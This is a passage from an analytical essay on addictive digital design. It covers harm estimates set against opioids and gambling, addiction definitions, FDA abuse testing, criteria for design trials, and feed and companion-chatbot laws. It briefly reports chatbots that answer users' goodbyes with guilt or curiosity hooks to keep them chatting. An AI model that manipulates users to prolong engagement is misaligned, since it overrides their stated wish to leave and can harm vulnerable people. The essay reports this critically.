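| Amphetamine, US, around 1970 | 320,000 addicted × 0.3, plus 1.7 million other abusers × 0.05 | 1,000 × 40 | about 220,000 |
| Gambling, worldwide | 80 million × 0.1 | left out | 8 million |
| Opioids, US, at the peak | 5 million addicted × 0.4 | 80,000 × 40 | 5.2 million |

All the fractions in the table, the 40 years per death and both opioid counts are assumptions, and the 1,000 amphetamine deaths are a generous guess. The fractions are meant to include all harm short of death, such as lost time, poor sleep and debt. Like Nutt's weights, they depend on judgement, but anyone who disagrees with one can change it and redo the calculation.

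We can roughly check the opioid figures against worldwide figures for all drugs other than alcohol and tobacco. *Initial Drug Sensitivity and Vulnerability to Substance Use Disorders* estimates that these drugs cause about 600,000 deaths a year and that 39.5 million people have drug use disorders. That is about 15 deaths a year for every 1,000 people with a disorder, close to the 16 given by the assumptions for opioids.

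Suppose a digital product has 10 million addicted users worldwide, or 100 million, which is 2 percent of the people on social media. The table shows how much healthy life each addicted user would have to lose in a year for the product to match the harm in each case. Because amphetamine and opioids were national crises, the table also shows how much each user would have to lose for the product to do as much harm per person in the world's population as those drugs did per person in their countries.

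| Case to match | With 10 million addicted | With 100 million addicted |
|---|---|---|
| Amphetamine, same total | 8 days | 19 hours |
| Opioids, same total | 190 days | 19 days |
| Gambling, same total | 292 days | 29 days |
| Amphetamine, same damage per person worldwide | 321 days | 32 days |
| Opioids, same damage per person worldwide | 12.5 years | 15 months |

The amphetamine epidemic looks easy to match in the first row only because that row spreads one country's harm over the whole world. The fourth row is the fairer comparison for a global product. Nobody can lose more than a year of healthy life in a year without dying, so a product would have to kill many of its users to match the last row.

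The choice of fractions matters most for gambling. If the average problem gambler loses 2 percent of a healthy year instead of 10, the estimate falls from 29 days to six, and at 20 percent it rises to 58. The opioid total varies less because more than half of it comes from deaths, which are easier to count than suffering.

### Lost time, lost sleep and deaths

Could an addicted user lose 30 days of healthy life a year without dying? A man might spend three more hours a day on a feed than he wants to, taking two from things he would rather do and one from sleep.

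The two waking hours a day add up to 730 a year. If an hour of unwanted scrolling is half as good as what he would have done instead, he loses the equivalent of 365 hours, or 23 waking days of 16 hours. If the missing sleep makes each following day 5 percent worse, he loses the equivalent of another 18 days. The total is 41 days a year. If 100 million people lost that much, the combined harm would exceed that of gambling or a worldwide amphetamine epidemic.

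Under less pessimistic assumptions, scrolling is nearly as good as the alternative, so he loses only a tenth of each hour's value, and the lost sleep makes his days 2 percent worse. The total then falls to about 12 days, and the combined harm to a hundred million such users would be less than half the harm from gambling.

If the 1.8 million ChatGPT users were all addicted and each lost the same 12 to 41 days a year, they would lose about 60,000 to 200,000 healthy years in total. The upper figure is close to the American amphetamine total. OpenAI did not measure whether these users were addicted.

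Deaths would change the result only if they were fairly common. If addiction to a feed raised a user's risk of dying by one in 10,000 a year, the average loss would grow by about a day and a half. At one in 1,000, it would grow by 15 days, and there would be 100,000 extra deaths a year among 100 million addicted users. Even if each of those users already lost 41 days to wasted time and poor sleep, the product would have to kill about 2.9 million of them a year to match the opioid crisis per person worldwide. That is more than the 2.6 million annual deaths attributed to alcohol in the same review, and there is no evidence that any digital product causes close to that many.

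The estimates so far cover only *h*, the harm to addicted users. For a product with 5 billion users, the largest term could be *u*, the effect on everyone else. If 100 million users are addicted and each of the other 4.9 billion loses the equivalent of half a day of healthy life a year, through distraction or envy, the total is 6.7 million healthy years, almost as much as the estimate for gambling. If they each gain half a day instead, from friendships or entertainment, the benefit cancels most of the harm from addiction, even on the pessimistic assumptions. Half a day is about 0.14 percent of a year, and no trial of giving up social media has measured its effects nearly that precisely.

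## How to tell addictive design from ordinary engagement

A regulator can restrict one feature without knowing how much harm the whole product does, but it must first distinguish features that trap people from features that people value. Time spent is a poor test, even though companies already record it, because people also give long hours to work, gardens and friends, usually without regretting it. Someone who reads a novel for six hours may finish it tired and delighted.

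*Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction* notes that some researchers think neither the frequency nor the amount of use is enough to call something an addiction, and that experts still disagree about binge-watching and heavy smartphone use. Light use can also be compulsive, as when a gambler loses the rent in a minute or two on a phone.

### When heavy use counts as an addiction

Psychologists argued over where to draw the line in the journal *Addiction* in 2017. Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren and colleagues (2017), in *How can we conceptualize behavioral addiction without pathologizing common behaviors*, objected that researchers kept finding new addictions in common pastimes, which could discredit the whole field. They wanted to keep the term for behaviour that seriously impairs or distresses a person over a long period. They would exclude a behaviour in any of four cases:

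1. An underlying disorder, such as depression, explains it better.
2. The person chooses it willingly despite the harm, as some top athletes do.
3. It takes a lot of time but causes no serious impairment or distress.
4. It is a way of coping.

In *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities*, Griffiths (2017) applied the same exclusions to drugs. Very few alcoholics would count as addicted under them, because many people drink to cope, many heavy drinkers are also depressed, and people generally take their first drink willingly. Griffiths would instead require a person to show all six components that he identifies as common to behavioural and drug addictions. Most questionnaires use less strict criteria, he wrote, so published addiction rates are probably too high.

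In *Behavioural addiction open definition 2.0*, Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues (2017) made a concession by narrowing the exclusion for coping to temporary coping with common stresses and losses. A widower who watches television all day for a month after the funeral would not count as addicted, but he might if he were still doing it three years later and had lost his job. They kept the exclusion for willing choice, because someone who has lost control is no longer choosing. They also doubted that tolerance and withdrawal mean much without a drug, since a keen gardener can want to garden more and hate to give it up without being addicted.

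Griffiths is right about underlying disorders, since a depressed man who can't stop gambling still has a gambling problem. But both sides require lasting harm to the person's life, and *Natural course of behavioral addictions*, which followed people for five years, treats reduced control as a key element. The best signs of addiction are therefore impairment and repeated failed attempts to stop, provided that both last. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* notes that the excessive involvement in the five-year study often passed, so a one-day survey will count some people whose problem is temporary.

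Children's behaviour needs to be judged separately. Billieux and colleagues would ask whether a child can't control the behaviour or is choosing it for reasons that make sense to them. A 12-year-old who plays a game every evening because all her friends are there may be choosing sensibly.

Even a clear case of addiction doesn't prove addictive design. *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale* describes people whose daydreaming damages their relationships and daily lives, even though no company designed it. The kind of product also matters. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) found addiction-like symptoms in some users of generative AI but opposed naming a new addiction. It treats language models as infrastructure, like the internet, and holds that people are rarely addicted to infrastructure itself. To find out whether a design is at fault,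 researchers have to change the design and see how people's use changes.

### How regulators judge a drug

Drug regulators try to spot an addictive product before the public has had time to become addicted to it. FDA's *Assessment of Abuse Potential of Drugs* (2017), the agency's guidance for companies, lists the eight factors that officials weigh under the Controlled Substances Act:

1. The drug's actual or relative potential for abuse
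2. Scientific evidence of its effects on the body
3. The state of scientific knowledge about it
4. Its history and current pattern of abuse
5. The scope, duration and significance of that abuse
6. The risk to public health
7. How likely it is to cause psychological or physical dependence
8. Whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug the law already controls

The list has no formula for combining the factors. The FDA does the scientific analysis, and the Drug Enforcement Administration makes the final decision. A new drug has little or no history of abuse, so its maker has to supply experimental evidence.

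If the drug acts on the brain, the company first tests it on animals, usually rats, to see whether they will work to get it and whether they respond to it as they do to a known drug of abuse. If these tests suggest the drug could be abused, or if patients report euphoria, the company usually goes on to study its abuse potential in humans.

The volunteers in that study are recreational users of similar drugs who are not currently dependent on them. They rate how much they like a drug on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. To qualify, a volunteer must rate a placebo between 40 and 60, and rate a known drug of abuse outside that range and at least 15 points away from the placebo. Each volunteer then takes the placebo, one or two doses of the known drug and at least three doses of the new one, on separate occasions and in random order. The highest dose is often two or three times what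 a patient would take. Neither the volunteers nor the staff know which is which. The volunteers rate the drug repeatedly for up to 24 hours and report whether they would take it again.

In the statistical analysis, researchers presume that the new drug is as open to abuse as the known one, and the company has to disprove this. Suppose the company has justified in advance why a difference of up to 10 points from placebo is negligible. A drug that scores 3 points above placebo, give or take 5, passes, but one that scores 8 points above, give or take 5, fails because the true difference could be 13. A small, imprecise study can't clear a drug because its margin of error is too wide.

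The FDA assesses physical dependence separately from abuse potential, because drugs that people don't tend to abuse, such as antidepressants, can also cause dependence. To check for it, researchers usually stop the drug at the end of an ordinary clinical trial and watch the patients for at least five half-lives. A half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of the drug, so for a drug with a half-life of 12 hours, they watch for at least two and a half days.

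### What carries over to software

The FDA's burden of proof would work well for technology products. A technology company usually tests a new feature on the assumption that it doesn't affect well-being, so a study too weak to detect harm can make the feature seem safe. Under the FDA's approach, the company would have to show that any increase in compulsive use was smaller than an agreed limit.

Researchers could adapt the two comparisons as well. They could replace the placebo with a plain version of the app that shows the newest posts first and has a last page. They could replace the known drug with a product that has a record of causing problems, such as an online slot game without real money. But users would notice which version they had, so their expectations could affect their answers.

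The liking scale is much less useful for software than for drugs. The FDA defines drug abuse as deliberate non-medical use, even once, for a psychological effect. Applied to software, that definition would count watching a funny video as abuse. Enjoyment is the main purpose of a game, so it isn't a warning sign the way euphoria is in a painkiller. A single session is also too short to reveal addiction to either drugs or software.

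Software changes constantly, unlike a pill's formula, so it is harder to decide when a company should repeat its tests. The FDA's practice suggests a partial answer. A controlled drug may need further assessment if the company changes the dose, how people take it or which patients it is for, but generic copies usually don't. Similarly, a company might have to repeat its tests if it changed what a recommendation system is trained to maximise or opened a product to children, but not if it moved a button.

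Companies could also withhold a feature from a random group of users for a year. Both groups would get every other update, so the comparison would isolate that feature's effect. If 2 percent of users without the feature became addicted, researchers would need about 14,000 users in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 2.5 percent among those with it. An app with a billion users could easily run a test of that size, though it would be enormous for a drug trial.

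Personalisation is harder to deal with because no two people get the same product. Regulators can't test a billion feeds, but they can test the procedure that creates them and look at its worst results as well as its average. If a recommendation system adds one minute a day for most people and three hours for one person in 100, the average increase is less than three minutes, and a regulator who looked only at that figure would miss nearly all of the problem.

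### Seven criteria and how to measure them

Seven kinds of evidence could help to identify addictive design. Each has its own way of misleading people.

| Criterion | Measurement | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People use it more than they say they want to | Ask how long they plan to spend, compare this with their logs, and ask the next day which sessions they regret | People overstate their good intentions |
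| People choose limits or pay for them | Offer a time limit free and at several prices | Those most in trouble may refuse it |
| Taking it away causes distress | Remove the feature or product from a random group for several weeks and track mood and craving | People also miss useful tools and friends |
| Wanting rises as liking falls | Over several months, record enjoyment and the payment people demand to go without | People demand more if their friends or work depend on the product |
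| Harm grows with exposure | Assign different amounts of use at random and measure sleep, mood and work | Slow harms may not appear during the trial |
| A feature raises use without raising value | Assign the feature at random and compare use, enjoyment and results | Some benefits are hard to measure |
| The company knows of these effects | Inspect its experiments, targets and internal messages | A careless company may have looked for nothing |

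Unwanted use and use without added value are closest to what addictive design means, because identifying either involves comparing what people do with what they would choose. Distress, growing desire and harm are evidence of addiction itself, which is a more serious finding. What a company knew matters mostly for assigning blame, since a feature is just as addictive if its designers never suspected it. But outsiders may learn from a company's old experiments what would take them years to study themselves.

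People's stated wishes may be no more genuine than their behaviour. Someone who says he'd rather read Tolstoy than watch videos may be trying to impress the interviewer, or himself. That is a reason to rely on choices with consequences, such as the time limits that people set and were willing to pay for in the experiments by Allcott and colleagues. The next-day question also helps, because it is about a particular hour rather than the sort of person someone hopes to be.

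It is also difficult to measure how much people value an app from payments alone. Suppose a feature raises daily use from 60 to 75 minutes, but people with and without it both demand $5 to give up the app for a week. The extra 15 minutes a day then seems to be worth nothing to users. If people with the feature demanded $8 instead, they might be enjoying the app more or craving it more, and researchers would need enjoyment ratings to tell which.

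A feature shouldn't have to meet all seven criteria before anyone acts. If a randomised test shows that a feature causes unwanted use, and users lose little without it, a regulator has a decent case for turning it off by default. Limiting access to a whole product takes much more away from users, so it should require evidence of addiction or serious harm.

### Autoplay, goodbyes and lesson reminders

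Autoplay probably raises use, since the Netflix users who turned it off in Schaffner's study watched less. The study was small, though, and some of the viewing they gave up may have been viewing they wanted. A parent cooking dinner, for example, may like having the next episode start on its own. Autoplay removes many more decisions per hour in a feed of 20-second clips than in a series of 50-minute episodes.

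A better trial would randomly set autoplay on or off for new users and let anyone change it with one tap. If most people who started with it off left it off, watched less and had fewer regrets the next day, autoplay would count as addictive design in that product. If most of them turned it on and were glad they had, it would be a convenience. Existing evidence supports turning autoplay off by default more than it supports banning it, and does not show whether autoplay causes addiction.

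There is stronger evidence against chatbots that resist goodbyes, because a user who says goodbye has just stated a preference. The manipulative replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept users chatting longer, but enjoyment explained none of the extra chatting, so the replies raised use without adding value. However, the effect was brief and nobody has shown that such replies make people addicted, so a feature can be a clear example of addictive design and still do little damage.

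If chatbots were banned from using guilt or curiosity to prolong an ordinary chat after a goodbye, users would lose almost nothing. But when someone who has been writing about suicide says goodbye, the chatbot should not simply end the conversation, so the rule could allow replies that offer help in an emergency.

A rise in use can be harmless. Suppose a woman wants to learn Spanish before she moves to Madrid, and asks an app to remind her to practice at seven each evening. The reminder makes her use the app more, which is why she asked for it. It helps her do what she would choose on reflection, so it is close to the opposite of addictive design.

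The same reminder could become addictive design if the company trained it only to bring people back. It might arrive five times a day, or warn her at 11.55 p.m. that she is about to lose a 400-day streak. She might then repeat an easy lesson to save the streak and learn nothing. To test whether reminders help people learn, the company could assign them at random and give everyone a Spanish test after three months. If people with reminders took 30 percent more lessons and scored better, the reminders would be helping. If they took more lessons but scored the same, the reminders would be increasing use without improving their Spanish. Reminders should also stay off for anyone who turns them off.

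### What the feed laws count as addictive

Legislators have mostly avoided tests like these. New York and California both passed laws on "addictive feeds" in 2024, and both define such a feed by how it works. Broadly, an addictive feed uses information about a person or their device to choose or rank media that other users have made or shared. Companies may not show one to a child without a parent's consent. The laws make exceptions, such as for posts from accounts the child has chosen to follow.

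This definition is easy to apply, because an inspector can check whether a feed is personalised without running a year-long trial, but it matches addiction poorly. It covers a personalised feed of violin lessons even if nobody has trouble leaving it, and excludes a chatbot that sends messages begging people to stay. It might also exclude a feed of videos generated for each viewer by the company's own AI, since no other user made or shared them. Laws on addictive feeds may therefore not cover "digital heroin" if it is ever developed.

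The table compares these laws with the main alternatives.

| Law | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Personalised feeds for under-18s | Signed in 2024; takes effect 180 days after the state attorney general issues final rules |
| California's SB 976 | Personalised feeds for under-18s | Signed in 2024; an appeals court let most of the rules before it stand in 2025 |
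| EU Digital Services Act | Risks from online platforms, including addictive features | In force; the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Unfair commercial practices, including addictive design | Proposed in November 2026 |
| New York's AI companion law | Chatbots that simulate a continuing relationship | In force since November 2025 |
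| California's SB 243 | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs | In force since January 2026 |
| China's rules on human-like AI | AI that imitates a person and interacts emotionally | Regulator published a draft in December 2025 |

### Europe's case against TikTok and its new proposal

The European Union's approach depends more on risk. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess the dangers their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommendations. The European Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm users, including children and vulnerable adults.

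The Commission also relied on research suggesting that a steady supply of new content can lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026). But the Commission doesn't have to prove that a particular share of users is addicted. A company can break the law by failing to look properly for a risk, so ignorance of the risk is a much weaker defence than it would be in a case about what executives knew.

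TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). In May, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) wrote that TikTok could still examine the evidence and reply before any final decision. A fine could reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover, which would be at least €1.8 billion based on estimated turnover for 2025. The Commission wants TikTok to change its basic design, such as by phasing out infinite scroll and adding effective breaks, including at night.

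Older European rules already covered some addictive designs, but Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that authorities had to judge them case by case. The Digital Services Act bans interfaces that impair free choice, but only on online platforms and only where consumer or data protection law doesn't already cover the practice. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend a similar ban to every business with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Act would also let the Commission add to a blacklist of deceptive designs without passing a new law, which should help with software that changes quickly.

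That proposal and another on children's safety, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). The Digital Fairness Act would add an off switch for addictive features, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). The act would also ban selling loot boxes, whose contents players see only after buying them, to minors.

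An off switch for features such as autoplay and endless scrolling could produce useful evidence, because regulators could count how many people use it. As a remedy, it depends on people finding the switch and keeping the features off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much of this to users. She advises European Digital Rights, a campaign group, and welcomes other parts of the plan. Turning these features off by default would answer much of her criticism and still let people turn them on.

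The Commission estimates that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or about €30 for each person in the EU. The estimate includes the value of lost time and covers hidden fees and other unfair practices as well as addictive design. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, find many valuable ideas in the proposal but question its scope and coherence. Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on it, and it would not apply until 12 months after entering into force.

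### Rules for companion chatbots

Governments moved faster on companion chatbots. Australia, California and New York all introduced enforceable rules between August and November 2025, after several deaths, according to *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026). The paper divides the rules into limits on access and content, measures against unhealthy relationships, and duties that make companies accountable.

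New York requires chatbot companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. California has similar rules and also requires chatbots to remind children every three hours to take a break. An early version of California's bill went much further towards regulating addictive design. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

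A reminder every three hours would rarely affect the average user of an AI companion, and it wouldn't stop the companion from replying in ways that keep someone from leaving after ten minutes. China's draft is closer to the criteria above. Under it, companies must not make dependence a design goal, must show a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and must not obstruct users who want to leave. According to *The Regulators Just Redrew Your Product Map*, a blog post by the design firm ZURB, China exempted productivity agents. That makes sense if an agent only books flights, but many people seek company from general assistants, so a rule based on a product's official purpose could miss these users.

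Britain plans to explore compulsory breaks in chatbots that children use (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Fraser and colleagues consider OpenAI's own rules on unhealthy relationships the most advanced, but find that the company provides too little accountability. They want companies to have a general duty of care towards users. Such a duty could cover manipulative tactics that nobody has invented yet, but companies would have trouble knowing in advance whether they had done enough. Published criteria would help them judge this.

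### Free speech and the proposed label

In the United States, the strongest legal objection to these laws is that they restrict speech. A feed consists of other people's posts, and choosing which to show can resemble an editor's work. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. It did not decide whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. Such feeds are the most open to the charge of addictive design, because the software learns what holds people's attention without anyone deciding what is worth showing.

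The trade group NetChoice also challenged California's feed law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the feed rule as a whole, because whether a personalised feed expresses anything depends on how it works. The court did block a rule that would have hidden like counts from children by default, and a lower court had already blocked the limits on notifications. Courts may therefore be more willing to accept rules on how a machine selects posts than rules on which information it may display.

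The quality of the evidence matters too. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed only a correlation with aggression. Randomised tests of a particular feature would give a state a much stronger case, though a court could agree that the feature does harm and still find that the law restricts too much speech.

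The law on chatbots is even less settled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's death was not prepared to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that early stage of the case. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

Khraishi and colleagues propose an official label, "Designated Addictive Systems", which could work like a drug schedule, with stricter duties for the products that receive it. The label would need a threshold, or officials could apply it to any popular product they disliked. A reasonable threshold would require a randomised trial to show that the system causes substantial unwanted use, and that some users suffer serious harm or repeatedly fail to stop. No one has run such a trial on a feed that generates video for each viewer, so no feed of this kind could receive the label yet.

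A compulsory warning raises its own free-speech problem. American courts usually let governments require companies to give customers factual and uncontroversial information, but they are stricter when the message is disputed. Companies could easily challenge a warning that says "This product is addictive" while experts disagree about the diagnosis. A government with trial evidence could more easily defend a specific finding, such as "In a trial, this feature added 40 minutes a day that users said they didn't want."

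A rule against manipulative goodbye messages would probably be easier to defend than a ban on personalised feeds, because it would restrict only a few sentences shown after the user has tried to leave, and there is experimental evidence of their effect. A ban on personalised feeds would affect everything a child might see, and the evidence that ranking itself causes addiction is much weaker.
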